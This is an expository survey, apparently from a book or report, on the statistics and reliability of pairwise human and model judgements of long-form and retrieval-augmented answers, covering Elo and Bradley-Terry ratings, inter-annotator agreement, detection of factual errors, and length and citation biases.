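With more than two systems, a plain average of win rates can mislead. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena, notes that such an average ignores how strong each system's opponents were. A mediocre system that mostly meets weak opponents can look better than a good one that mostly meets strong ones.

Elo ratings allow for this by updating after every comparison. The system first calculates the score it expects from the current ratings, then moves each rating in proportion to the surprise. Tang and colleagues give the update as

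$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + K(y - E)$$

where *y* is the result (1, 0.5 or 0), *E* is the expected score and *K* sets the size of the steps. Suppose two systems start at 1000, *K* is 32, and each wins once. The system that wins first rises to 1016. Because it is now the favourite, its later loss costs it 17.5 points, and it ends on 998.5 while its opponent has 1001.5. Their records are identical, and only the order of the votes separates them. That makes sense for chess players, whose form changes, but not for a fixed set of answers.

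The Bradley-Terry model has no such problem because it uses all the votes at once. It gives each system a strength θ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

A computer then finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that the website switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry because it is better for statistical estimation. Leaderboards usually still show the results on the Elo scale, which multiplies the differences in strength by 400/ln 10, or about 174. Only the gaps between ratings have a meaning. For two systems the gap follows directly from the win rate *p*:

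$$\text{gap} = 400 \times \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The 59 per cent in the example corresponds to a gap of about 63 points, and the ends of its confidence interval correspond to gaps of about 3 and 127. Printing only "63" on a leaderboard would therefore greatly overstate the precision that 100 questions can provide. Chiang and colleagues account for this uncertainty by ranking one model below another only if their intervals don't overlap.

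If every system is compared only with the same opponent, as in the comparisons with human-written answers in *RAG-QA Arena*, Bradley-Terry ratings rank the systems in the same order as their win rates and add no information. The ratings become useful when systems are compared with different opponents.

The Bradley-Terry model does not account for ties, so most studies count each tie as half a win for both sides. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing answers based on scientific literature, does this and then resamples the votes 100 times to calculate its intervals. Dropping the 22 ties from the example study would leave the new system with 48 wins in 78 comparisons, or 61.5 per cent, and increase its lead from 63 Elo points to 82. Davidson's model, an extension of Bradley-Terry that gives ties a separate probability, also produces a lead of 82 points here. Elo gaps from two studies are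 comparable only if both handled ties in the same way.

Tang and colleagues tested whether ties should change ratings. They went through the votes in three datasets in order, predicting each result from the ratings so far and then updating the ratings. Skipping the update after a tie improved prediction accuracy by an average of 0.5 to 3.0 per cent in relative terms, depending on the rating system. The gain is small, but it fits their finding that ties depend more on the question than on how closely matched the two systems are.

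Giving each system a single strength score is a strong assumption. If A scores 59 per cent against B, and B scores 59 per cent against C, the scoring model implies that A will score 67 per cent against C, whether or not anyone has compared the two. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. The larger of two Llama 3 models beat the smaller in 64.7 per cent of their direct comparisons, excluding ties, but their results against opponents they had in common implied only 60.3 per cent.

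When two versions of the same model were compared, the log-odds of the better one winning were 1.37 times what Bradley-Terry predicts, so a predicted win rate of 70 per cent became about 76. Counting ties as half a win lowered the multiplier to 1.19. Related models also tied more often, which partly hid the effect. The proposed explanation is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so the better one wins more consistently than its general rating suggests.

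The order of the leaderboard hardly changed when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for this. But a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the previous one should have people compare the two directly. The same advice probably applies to retrieval-augmented systems that share a language model and differ only in their retriever, although Bakshi and colleagues didn't study such pairs.

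### When votes go round in circles

*ELSPR* (2025), which studies model judges, identifies two causes of cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The answers may be so similar that the judge can hardly tell them apart, or each may be better on some qualities and worse on others.

Cycles can also arise when every judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose one judge cares most about correctness, another about coverage and the third about readability:

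| Judge's main concern | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A | B | C |
| Coverage | B | C | A |
| Readability | C | A | B |

If two of three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, the Bradley-Terry model would give all three answers the same strength. The answers would look equally good even though the judges disagree about what matters. A separate vote on each criterion would reveal that disagreement.

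Most evidence on how often cycles occur comes from model judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers of three systems at a time. Its verdicts were inconsistent on 4.0 per cent of questions when the systems differed clearly in quality and on 8.5 per cent when all three were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on more than 20 per cent in both cases. The inconsistencies mostly averaged out across questions, leaving no complete cycle between systems overall, but the ranking still depended on which system was used as the baseline. Comparing every pair of systems and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's.

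### Testing several criteria at once

A study that tests several criteria is more likely to find a difference by accident than a study that tests one. Suppose two systems are equally good on all seven criteria in a study, and each test has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 per cent. The figure is lower when criteria overlap, as breadth and depth of coverage do, but the problem remains.

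Holm's method is a standard correction for running several tests. It compares each test's *p*-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no difference, with a limit. The limit for the smallest *p*-value is 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the limit for the next smallest is 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on until a *p*-value exceeds its limit. The 59 per cent win rate for comprehensiveness has a *p*-value of about 0.04. Since the study also tested correctness, the limit is 0.025, so the lead on comprehensiveness is no longer significant.

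Another correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg method, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences that a study declares significant. Either method works only if it covers every comparison the researchers made, including those they left out of the paper, so *evalci* applies its corrections to all of them.

### What agreement between judges measures

Inter-annotator agreement measures whether a second group of judges would vote the same way on the same pairs. The statistics so far don't show this, because they describe uncertainty about the systems.

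The raw percentage of matching verdicts is hard to interpret because judges sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the comparison of human and model judges in *RAG-QA Arena* used, corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of pairs on which two judges agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each judge picks the first answer 45 per cent of the time, the second 35 per cent and a tie 20 per cent. They would agree by chance on 36.5 per cent of pairs (0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20²). If they actually agree on 60 per cent, kappa is 0.37, which means their agreement is 37 per cent of the way from chance to perfect.

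Kappa can be low even when judges usually agree. If one system is so good that two judges each pick it 90 per cent of the time and never declare a tie, they would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance. An actual agreement of 85 per cent then gives a kappa of only 0.17.

Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreements instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among the judges with the disagreement expected from chance. It uses the same scale as kappa, and a negative value means that judges disagree more than chance would predict. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha can handle any number of judges and missing votes. It can also treat a split between "A is better" and "tie" as milder than a split between "A is better" and "B is better".

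A low alpha has at least two possible explanations. The judges may be careless or misunderstand the task, or the two answers may be so nearly equal that even careful judges disagree. Better judges would help only in the first case. Alpha alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so researchers need other evidence.

### CrowdRAG-25: seven votes on each pair

Gienapp and colleagues provide that evidence for retrieval-augmented answers. Their collection, CrowdRAG-25, contains responses to 301 search topics, and people judged the responses to 65 of them. Each topic has six responses of about 250 words. Human writers and GPT-4o each wrote a bulleted list, an essay and a news article, working from the same 20 passages.

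Six responses per topic make 15 pairs, or 975 pairs across all topics. Crowdworkers also saw 377 of these in reverse order, bringing the total to 1,352. Five crowdworkers judged each pair on seven criteria, and 420 crowdworkers made 47,320 judgements in all. They could give a neutral answer on every criterion except overall quality.

A questionnaire of 15 pairs paid $5.50 and took an average of 25 minutes. Judging cost $3,672.54 in total, including pilot studies and fees, and Gienapp and colleagues put the price at $0.06 per judgement, or $0.30 for a verdict from five judges. At that pace, a judge spent about 100 seconds on each pair, enough to read two responses quickly and answer seven questions. (They also give a figure of 0.6 minutes per judgement, but 25 minutes for 105 judgements is closer to a quarter of a minute each.)

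The table shows the exact wording of each question and the values of alpha.

| Criterion | "Which response…" | All votes | Weak judges removed | Near-equal pairs also removed | Pointwise ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical correctness | "better answers the query?" | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Logical coherence | "is easier to follow?" | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Stylistic coherence | "has a more consistent writing style?" | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
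| Broad coverage | "looks at more aspects of the topic?" | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Deep coverage | "explains things more in detail?" | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Internal consistency | "is clearer about how different views fit together?" | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Overall quality | "is better overall?" | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Mean | | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

The mean of 0.19 for all votes is poor. Gienapp and colleagues estimated each judge's competence statistically from patterns in the votes. They then dropped roughly the least competent quarter while keeping at least three votes on every pair, which raised the mean to 0.41.

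They then classed a pair as near-equal if the five judges reached no majority on at least four of the seven criteria, which was true of about a fifth of the pairs. Removing these pairs as well raised the mean to 0.48. Removing only the near-equal pairs and keeping all the judges gave 0.27, so weak judges seem to have been the bigger problem.

Part of the improvement is automatic. Removing the pairs on which judges disagreed leaves pairs with higher agreement, and filtering judges by competence inferred from their votes tends to remove people who vote differently from the others. The 0.48 figure therefore describes only the remaining votes, and a new study shouldn't expect to reach it without similar filtering.

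Judgments by three of the researchers give better evidence that the near-equal pairs were hard to separate. Their mean alpha on 30 of these pairs was 0.03, compared with −0.07 for the crowdworkers on the whole set of near-equal pairs. If the crowdworkers' carelessness had been the only cause of their disagreement, the researchers should have agreed with each other much more. The researchers also chose the neutral answer more often, while crowdworkers tended to pick a side, which adds to disagreement when two responses are nearly equal.

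Judges agreed more on coverage than on topical correctness. In the full set of votes, agreement was 0.28 for coverage and 0.19 for topical correctness. After both corrections the gap was small, at 0.51 and 0.48. One plausible reason is that readers can see which response has more aspects or more detail, but they have to judge what the user wanted to decide which one better answers the query.

The pointwise ratings come from a smaller test, in which five people scored each of 47 responses on four-point scales. Even after the correction for weak judges, the ratings had a mean alpha of 0.21, about half the 0.41 for pairwise votes with the same correction.

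Gienapp and colleagues also measured how closely the verdicts on different criteria matched, using Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The highest correlation was 0.57, between broad and deep coverage, and the lowest was 0.18, between broad coverage and logical coherence. Topical correctness correlated at 0.42 with broad coverage and 0.46 with deep coverage. Overall quality correlated most strongly with topical correctness, at 0.52; its correlations with the two kinds of coverage were 0.42 and 0.43.

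They take these modest correlations as a sign that judges could tell the criteria apart. That is probably partly true, but noise also lowers correlations. Two criteria that judges never distinguished would still show a correlation well below 1 if the votes on each were unreliable.

Gienapp and colleagues fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model within each topic and converted the ranks into grades from 1 to 6, with 6 the best. GPT-4o's responses averaged 4.2 for both topical correctness and overall quality, while the human-written ones averaged 2.9 and 2.8. In *RAG-QA Arena*, by contrast, judges preferred the human-written answers, but the writers usually had more source material than the model. In Gienapp and colleagues' study, the writers and GPT-4o had the same passages, and the writers earned $2.50 for about ten minutes' work.

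Across all three styles, GPT-4o's lead was significant on every criterion except the two kinds of coverage. It averaged 3.9 on each of those, and the human writers averaged 3.1. The averages for logical coherence were also 3.9 and 3.1, but that difference was significant. The non-significant results clearly don't show that people and the model covered the topics equally well. The number of judgements doesn't settle whether coverage differed, because all 47,320 concern only 65 topics.

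Format may have affected the votes on coverage. Human writers used an average of 4.4 documents in their bulleted lists, fewer than in their essays or news articles, yet judges graded the lists highest of the three for broad coverage. A list makes separate points easy to count, which could make a response seem broader than it is. But a writer can also cover more aspects from fewer documents, so the judges weren't necessarily wrong.

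GPT-4o also judged the pairs that people had seen in both orders, using the same instructions as the crowdworkers. Its 10,556 judgements cost $44.70. When it judged one criterion at a time, its verdicts on the two orders agreed with an alpha of 0.87 for topical correctness and 0.86 for overall quality. But its agreement with the human verdicts was close to chance, at 0.12 for topical correctness, 0.06 for broad coverage and 0.00 for deep coverage. Its verdicts on different criteria also correlated strongly with each other, which suggests that they all reflected one general preference. Asking about all seven criteria at once made little difference to its agreement with people. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and had written half of the responses, so these figures may not be typical of model judges today.

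None of the seven questions asks whether a response is true or consistent with its sources, because judges would have had to check each response closely against those sources. The alpha of 0.48 for topical correctness therefore measures agreement about which response better answers the query. Agreement would be perfect even if all five judges preferred the same well-written but false response.

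## Can human judges tell whether a long answer is correct?

Measuring how accurate judges are, and not just how often they agree, requires pairs of answers with known errors. Findeis, Weers and colleagues built 100 such pairs for *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). A language model answered each question twice, usually in about five sentences, and the researchers planted one to three factual errors, such as wrong names, dates or numbers, in one of the answers. Three people without specialist knowledge then compared every pair. They called a tie in 18 per cent of their votes and picked the more accurate answer in 76.8 per cent of the rest.

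If judges guessed, with a 50 per cent chance of being right, whenever they missed the errors, they must have recognised the better answer in about 54 per cent of the votes that weren't ties. The two answers were similar in style, which gave the judges little reason to prefer the worse one. In most evaluations the answers also differ in length and tone, and those differences are much easier to see than a wrong date.

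### Finding errors and omissions

One of the pairs is about the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The less accurate answer gives the architect, the dates of construction, the height, the angle of the lean and the yearly number of visitors. It also gives the number of storeys as nine, when the tower has eight, and lists "possibly sabotage" among the causes of the lean. A judge has to notice each claim that could be false, know or look up the truth, and decide how much an error such as the wrong number of storeys matters.

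Readers often fail at the first step. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers check chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. The annotators rated each answer as a whole, then went through it section by section. GPT-5 also searched the answers for errors. Medical experts and fact-checkers separately reviewed any section where the annotators disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.

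On average, an annotator flagged only 21 per cent of the sections in which the medical experts found errors, and 20 per cent of those in which the fact-checkers did. The rate was low in all three groups of annotators, including the medical professionals. False alarms were uncommon, as the medical experts found errors in 87 per cent of the sections that annotators flagged.

The 20 per cent figure depends on the reviewers' verdicts, and two fact-checkers who reviewed the same section agreed only 67 per cent of the time. Reviewers also read the comments from GPT-5 and the annotators before their final decision, so a persuasive but mistaken comment may have swayed them. Some of the errors they confirmed were missing information or bad citations, which the annotators' instructions didn't cover. On the other hand, apart from 35 sections in which the researchers expected a planted error, the reviewers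 saw only sections that an annotator or GPT-5 had flagged. Errors in other sections that both the annotators and GPT-5 missed weren't counted, which makes the annotators look better than they were. In their initial judgements of the disputed sections, made before reading any comments, the medical experts reported a major error 35 per cent of the time.

Annotators missed many of these errors when they rated whole answers. Of the longer answers that every annotator had rated fully accurate, most had an error in at least one section, and several had errors in more than half of their sections. Judges in pairwise comparisons could miss errors in the same way, because they usually vote on whole answers.

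Omissions are even harder to notice, because a judge has to know what belongs in the answer, either from knowing the subject or from reading a source. Wadhwa and colleagues gave crowdworkers a source article, a question and an answer. The workers listed the sentences from the article that the answer should have used and explained their rating. Even so, agreement on whether an answer was complete was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges) of 0.33. In one example, several workers pointed out that the answer left out the possibility that sherpas might not return, but they disagreed about whether the omission was major or minor.

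### What judges can check an answer against

Some evaluations give judges only the question and the two answers. *RAG-QA Arena* required judges to treat doubtful claims as untruthful, so an unfamiliar true claim counted against an answer just as a false one did.

Other evaluations supply the system's own sources. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, did so for a version of GPT-3 that searched the web, collected quotations and wrote an answer from them. The judges were trained contractors, most of them with a university degree. They read each answer with its quotations, rated how trustworthy the sources were and marked how well the sources supported each claim. Then they compared the two answers on several points before giving an overall verdict. A comparison took about ten minutes. Two contractors agreed 73 per cent of the time, with a tie against a win counted as half an agreement.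 (For most of the project, everything except the overall verdict was optional in nine comparisons out of ten, so this figure doesn't describe the full procedure.)

Nakano and colleagues did not require the contractors to research the facts independently, which they considered too difficult and subjective. The contractors accepted a claim if a reliable reference supported it or if it was common knowledge. This is easier to judge than whether the claim is true. When asked whether making a wish brings success, WebGPT once answered that you can make a wish come true "by the power of thought". It sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources for answers of this kind. Since the quotation might fully support the claim, a contractor could catch such an answer only by distrusting the source.

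Nakano and colleagues also warn that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that judges will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. An answer can pass every check for support even if it quotes the one study in its favour and omits ten against it.

The third option is to let judges search for themselves. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* had 20 volunteers, mostly graduate students in computer science, compare answers without seeing any retrieved passages. The volunteers could use search engines, and the organisers suggested keeping to Wikipedia, although Xu and colleagues describe them as having no access to external information. The volunteers spent about two minutes on each pair, which leaves little time to look anything up, and many said they didn't know enough about the technical topics to judge correctness.

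The volunteers could still see large differences. They judged human answers more factually correct and sensible than the model's in 76 per cent of 86 votes, and preferred the model's in 2 per cent. They saw almost no difference between answers the model wrote from relevant passages and answers it wrote from random ones. On factual correctness, answers from relevant passages won 28 per cent of 82 votes, answers from random passages won 35 per cent, and the rest were ties. Those votes alone can't show whether the answers were equally accurate or the volunteers were unable to tell which were better. Equal accuracy is plausible, because a comparison of wording showed that the model hardly used its passages.

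Nakano and colleagues also compared WebGPT's answers, with the references removed, to the most popular answers on Reddit. They told a new group of contractors to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious. WebGPT won 69 per cent of these comparisons. In the comparison with references, it won 56 per cent against people using the same browsing tool. The difference between these results doesn't measure the effect of evidence, because the opponents, contractors and instructions also changed. Nakano and colleagues trust the comparison with references more, because checking facts without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine.

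The evidence is better on how well people judge single sentences when they can search freely. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, using online research. Individual ratings were 75.1 per cent accurate against labels from high-quality raters, and the majority verdict on each sentence was 80.6 per cent accurate. If mistakes on different sentences are independent, someone with 75.1 per cent accuracy would judge every sentence in an eight-sentence answer correctly about 10 per cent of the time. The raters averaged 25 sentences an hour, so checking two answers of that length would take nearly 40 minutes.

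Even in this task, a true sentence counted as "inaccurate" if the rater found no evidence for it. Raters could label a sentence "unsupported" or "disputed", and Jain and colleagues counted both labels as "inaccurate".

### What specialists notice

Xu and colleagues tested whether people who know the subject judge answers differently. They hired 13 specialists in seven fields, each with at least a bachelor's degree in their field, to compare 140 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. In 75 pairs, one answer came from a person and the other from GPT-3, which wrote without retrieving documents. In the other 65, both answers came from people, and one had more upvotes. The specialists made 260 judgements and wrote a paragraph of reasons for each. They reported spending 15 to 30 minutes per question and were paid $3.25 for each judgement, or $845 in total.

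| Field | Specialists | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| History | 3 | 0.65 |
| Biology | 3 | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 0.50 |
| Economics | 2 | 0.40 |
| Chemistry, law, technology | 1 each | – |

With only 20 pairs in each field, the differences between these figures could easily be due to chance. The figures also measure agreement about which answer was better overall, not how often specialists agree about facts. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to specialists weighing an answer's qualities differently.

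Xu and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen reasons that specialists gave for their choices with 50 written by WebGPT's contractors. The specialists mentioned factuality 36 times and the contractors 20 times. Completeness decided 12 of the specialists' choices and 6 of the contractors'. The contractors more often based their choices on whether an answer was concise or specific, which a reader can judge without knowing the subject.

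The gap in factuality is too large to be sampling chance, but a difference of 12 to 6 could well be. The comparison also wasn't controlled. The two groups judged different questions and answers from different models. The specialists had to give reasons, while for the contractors this was optional, and the specialists' explanations were about three times as long. Longer explanations tend to mention more things. A judge can also mention factuality and still get the facts wrong.

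Two of the specialists' explanations show how knowledge of a subject helps in judging answers and where it can fail. One specialist rejected an answer about blood clots because it suggested that blood thinners break clots down, which they don't. Another compared two answers on why men go bald on top but keep the hair at the sides, and preferred the one that gave both a hormonal and an environmental cause. The specialist added that both answers had left out genetics, an omission that a reader who knew only what the answers contained could not have noticed. But the environmental cause was sun exposure, which is a doubtful explanation for ordinary baldness, so the specialist may have judged the answer more complete because of a false claim.

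### Confident answers seem to contain fewer errors

The tone of an answer can also affect how many errors a judge notices. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this by having language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under different instructions. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain". Crowdworkers who couldn't see the instructions marked whether each text contained various kinds of error. The researchers carefully marked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

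The crowdworkers found too few factual errors in general. They missed more in the assertive texts and fewer in the cautious ones. By the researchers' count, the cautious texts contained fewer factual errors than texts written without any instruction about tone, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers thought that they contained more. Caution therefore made the texts more accurate and made them look less accurate. (These results leave out refusals to answer, which rose from 3.5 to 24 per cent under the cautious instruction.)

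Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own markings aren't strictly unbiased, and they had expected tone to matter. But a separate result also suggests that general impressions affect judgements of fact. As an attention check, they included some responses that belonged to a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although their instructions were to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request.

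When judges compare two retrieval-augmented systems, this bias would favour the one that hedges less. They may well rate a flat answer as more correct than one that includes a caveat that the retrieved documents are inconclusive.

### An attention check that most workers failed

Some judges give wrong verdicts because they don't read carefully, and studies often include an obvious error to identify these judges. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 crowdworkers to mark errors in short, machine-written hotel highlights, and showed them each hotel's full description. Each worker received eight ordinary examples and two attention checks. In one check, the highlight for a hotel in Dubai listed views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Only 24 per cent of the workers passed the checks, even though they earned a bonus for passing.

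Schmidtová and colleagues report that many workers marked too much. When in-house experts checked 60 of the marked passages, 32 contained no error. Workers overmarked more with longer descriptions, and the researchers suspect that they marked information as false when they couldn't quickly find it in the description. The result therefore doesn't show that three in four people can't notice an error that puts the Hudson River in Dubai.

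Earlier judgements of similar highlights involved a simpler task. Thirty people rated each highlight as having no errors, a hallucination, a contradiction or both, and each person completed one attention check containing a prominent hallucination. Schmidtová and colleagues removed everyone who failed the check, which left 19 to 22 judgements per highlight, so roughly two thirds had passed. The people and the checks were different, but the higher pass rate suggests that much of the 76 per cent failure rate came from the difficulty of marking exact passages. Neither task involved comparing long answers, which have more text to check and often no source to check it against.

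### What the remedies cost and whether they work

Better judgements of correctness mostly take more time, as these protocols show.

| Source | Judges | Task | Minutes per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hurdles to Progress* | Volunteers | Choose between two answers | 2 |
| Nakano and colleagues | Trained contractors | Assess support for claims, then choose | 10 |
| Xu and colleagues | Specialists | Choose and write a paragraph of reasons | 15–30 |

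Research reports take even longer to judge. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, paid five experts about $31 an hour to rank computer science reports, three at a time. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes and so cost around $25. The experts agreed only 55 per cent of the time.

Experts can question claims that a lay reader would accept, but they may not read every claim. The medical professionals in Cecil and Freedman's study missed most errors too. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that even experts can be lazy when they assess citations, and recommends giving them clear criteria and tools that show the relevant passages. Hwang and colleagues found that the depth of an expert's knowledge affects the verdict, so a degree in the broad field may not be enough for a specialised question.

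Giving judges evidence is the most clearly tested remedy. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, accepted its verdicts on sentences where its confidence was high, and had people judge the other 280. The combined verdicts were 89.3 per cent accurate when people judged without help and 91.3 per cent accurate when they also saw the fact-checker's search results and quotations. People judged only about 15 per cent of the sentences, so the overall gain of 2 points implies a gain of roughly 14 points on the sentences they judged.

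When people saw the fact-checker's verdict, explanation and confidence as well as the evidence, they relied on the fact-checker too much, including when it was wrong. As people got better with practice, the evidence alone stopped helping them, and the most directive kinds of help made them less accurate. The evidence in this experiment came from a fresh search, so passages that a system has chosen to justify its own answer may not help judges in the same way.

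Another remedy is to have judges mark errors before they choose. This makes them look at individual claims, but they still miss some errors and mark some text that is correct. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) checked 108 passages that people had marked as errors and found that 49 marks were correct and 31 were plainly wrong. The rest were partly right, in the wrong category or impossible to decide.

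*LLMs as Span Annotators* still defends span annotation because, unlike a score alone, the marks show what is wrong with a text.

People also leave many errors unmarked. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that people had labelled consistent with their sources. When people reviewed possible errors that a language model had suggested, they raised the number of known errors in the whole collection from 1,627 to 2,131.

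Adding judges helps only if the organisers combine the marks sensibly. If each of three independent judges has a 20 per cent chance of noticing an error, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one will notice it, but only a 10 per cent chance that at least two will. A majority rule would discard most of the errors the judges found. It is better to collect every mark and have someone check each one, as Cecil and Freedman did, although this adds another round of paid work.

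None of these studies tested whether marking errors first leads to better choices between two answers. The nearest evidence comes from *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares paired choices with scoring against a detailed list of criteria. Paired choices were faster, with a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73 for scoring, and better at identifying the outputs that the researchers had designed to be higher quality. Their better accuracy may be partly because those outputs were usually longer. When the researchers reversed which output was longer, they estimated that about 66 per cent of the paired choices' advantage over chance was associated with length. The result may therefore count less against slow, detailed marking than it seems to.

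Written reasons take less work to add, and organisers mostly use them to check the judges. Under the guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), judges write one to three sentences per choice, which are used only for auditing and quality control. The guidelines recommend spending 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, and pairs judged in less than 3 minutes are flagged. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), a study of literary passages, the researchers looked for reasons that were generic or contradicted the vote, and excluded anyone who had used AI to write their reasons.

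Neither study tested whether requiring reasons makes votes more accurate, but written reasons let other people check the facts behind a vote. Only the specialist's paragraph on baldness revealed that the choice depended partly on a claim about the sun.

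## What does an overall preference reveal about the two criteria?

An overall vote records which answer a judge preferred, but not how much correctness and comprehensiveness each contributed to the choice. A vote for answer B from the earlier example doesn't show whether the judge accepted its three false claims for the sake of its coverage or never noticed them.

Collecting more votes doesn't help. In a simple model, an answer's chance of winning depends on its lead on each criterion, multiplied by how much judges care about that criterion:

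$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2)}}$$

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the first answer's leads in correctness and coverage, as judges perceive them, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights. A win rate of 60 per cent over many votes means that the weighted sum is about 0.4. Correctness might contribute all 0.4 and coverage nothing, or coverage might contribute 1.0 and correctness −0.6, so a system could have this win rate whether it is more or less accurate than its rival.

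Judges may also have different priorities. If 60 per cent of them consider only correctness and the rest only coverage, an answer that is more correct but less complete also wins 60 per cent of the votes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) analyses votes that depend on such hidden differences. It proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes ranks answers by Borda count, which here means how often each answer wins on average against the others. The rating combines all the judges' priorities, and nobody can separate them using the rating alone.

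Breaking an overall vote down takes further information, such as separate votes on each criterion, experts' written reasons or measurements of the answers themselves.

### Explaining votes by the features of the answers

Measurements are the easiest of these to add afterwards, because a computer can count words or citations in answers that people have already judged. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, added such counts to the Bradley-Terry model:

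$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j+\sum_k \gamma_k z_k)}}$$

Each *z* is the normalised difference between the two answers in one feature. LMSYS used length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. If longer answers win more often than the models' strengths θ predict, the coefficient γ for length is positive.

A coefficient of this kind shows only that a feature is correlated with winning. Judges may have been responding to something else that tends to accompany it. Longer answers, for example, usually contain more information. In controlled experiments, Hu et al. (2025), *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that length affects model judges' preferences through the amount of information in an answer. If the same is true of people, a coefficient for length partly measures comprehensiveness, and correcting for length removes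 some of what the evaluation should reward. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) acknowledges that deciding what counts as a distorting influence is partly a matter of interpretation. It also warns that its later correction for positive tone is observational, since answers with a positive tone may really be better.

Regression also works poorly when features nearly always occur together. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) explains that separating the effects of several factors requires data in which all their combinations can occur. When two factors were correlated in the training data, Bradley-Terry models predicted preferences well on new examples with the same correlation, but did much worse on examples that broke it. To separate correctness from coverage, a study therefore needs enough pairs in which the more complete answer is less correct.

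Word counts can't show whether an answer is true, so some studies use human judgements as the features. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts and another group rate the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. They used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. The raters may have cared little about factual errors, or they may not have noticed them. The crowdworkers who marked the errors also missed some, and measuring a feature unreliably usually makes its estimated effect too small.

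### *Search Arena*: more citations, whether or not they help

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the regression to answers that language models wrote after searching the web. Over seven weeks in 2025, visitors to a section of Chatbot Arena held 24,069 conversations with such models and voted in 12,652 of them. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries. Only 19.3 per cent of the questions were requests for a simple fact.

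| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning with a lead of one unit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length, all questions | 0.334 | 58 |
| Length, simple factual questions | 0.156 | 54 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 57 |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 | 57 |

The last column converts each coefficient into a probability of winning when the two models are equally strong. One unit on a normalised scale is usually one standard deviation, a typical amount by which two answers differ. The effects are modest, since even a clearly longer answer would lose about 42 per cent of the time.

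The coefficients for length and number of citations seem to come from separate regressions. Longer answers have room for more citations, so part of the 0.209 coefficient for citations may be an effect of length. Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis "purely correlational" and point out that factuality and coverage may also correlate with the number of citations. Users might have preferred answers with more citations because those answers were more complete or more accurate.

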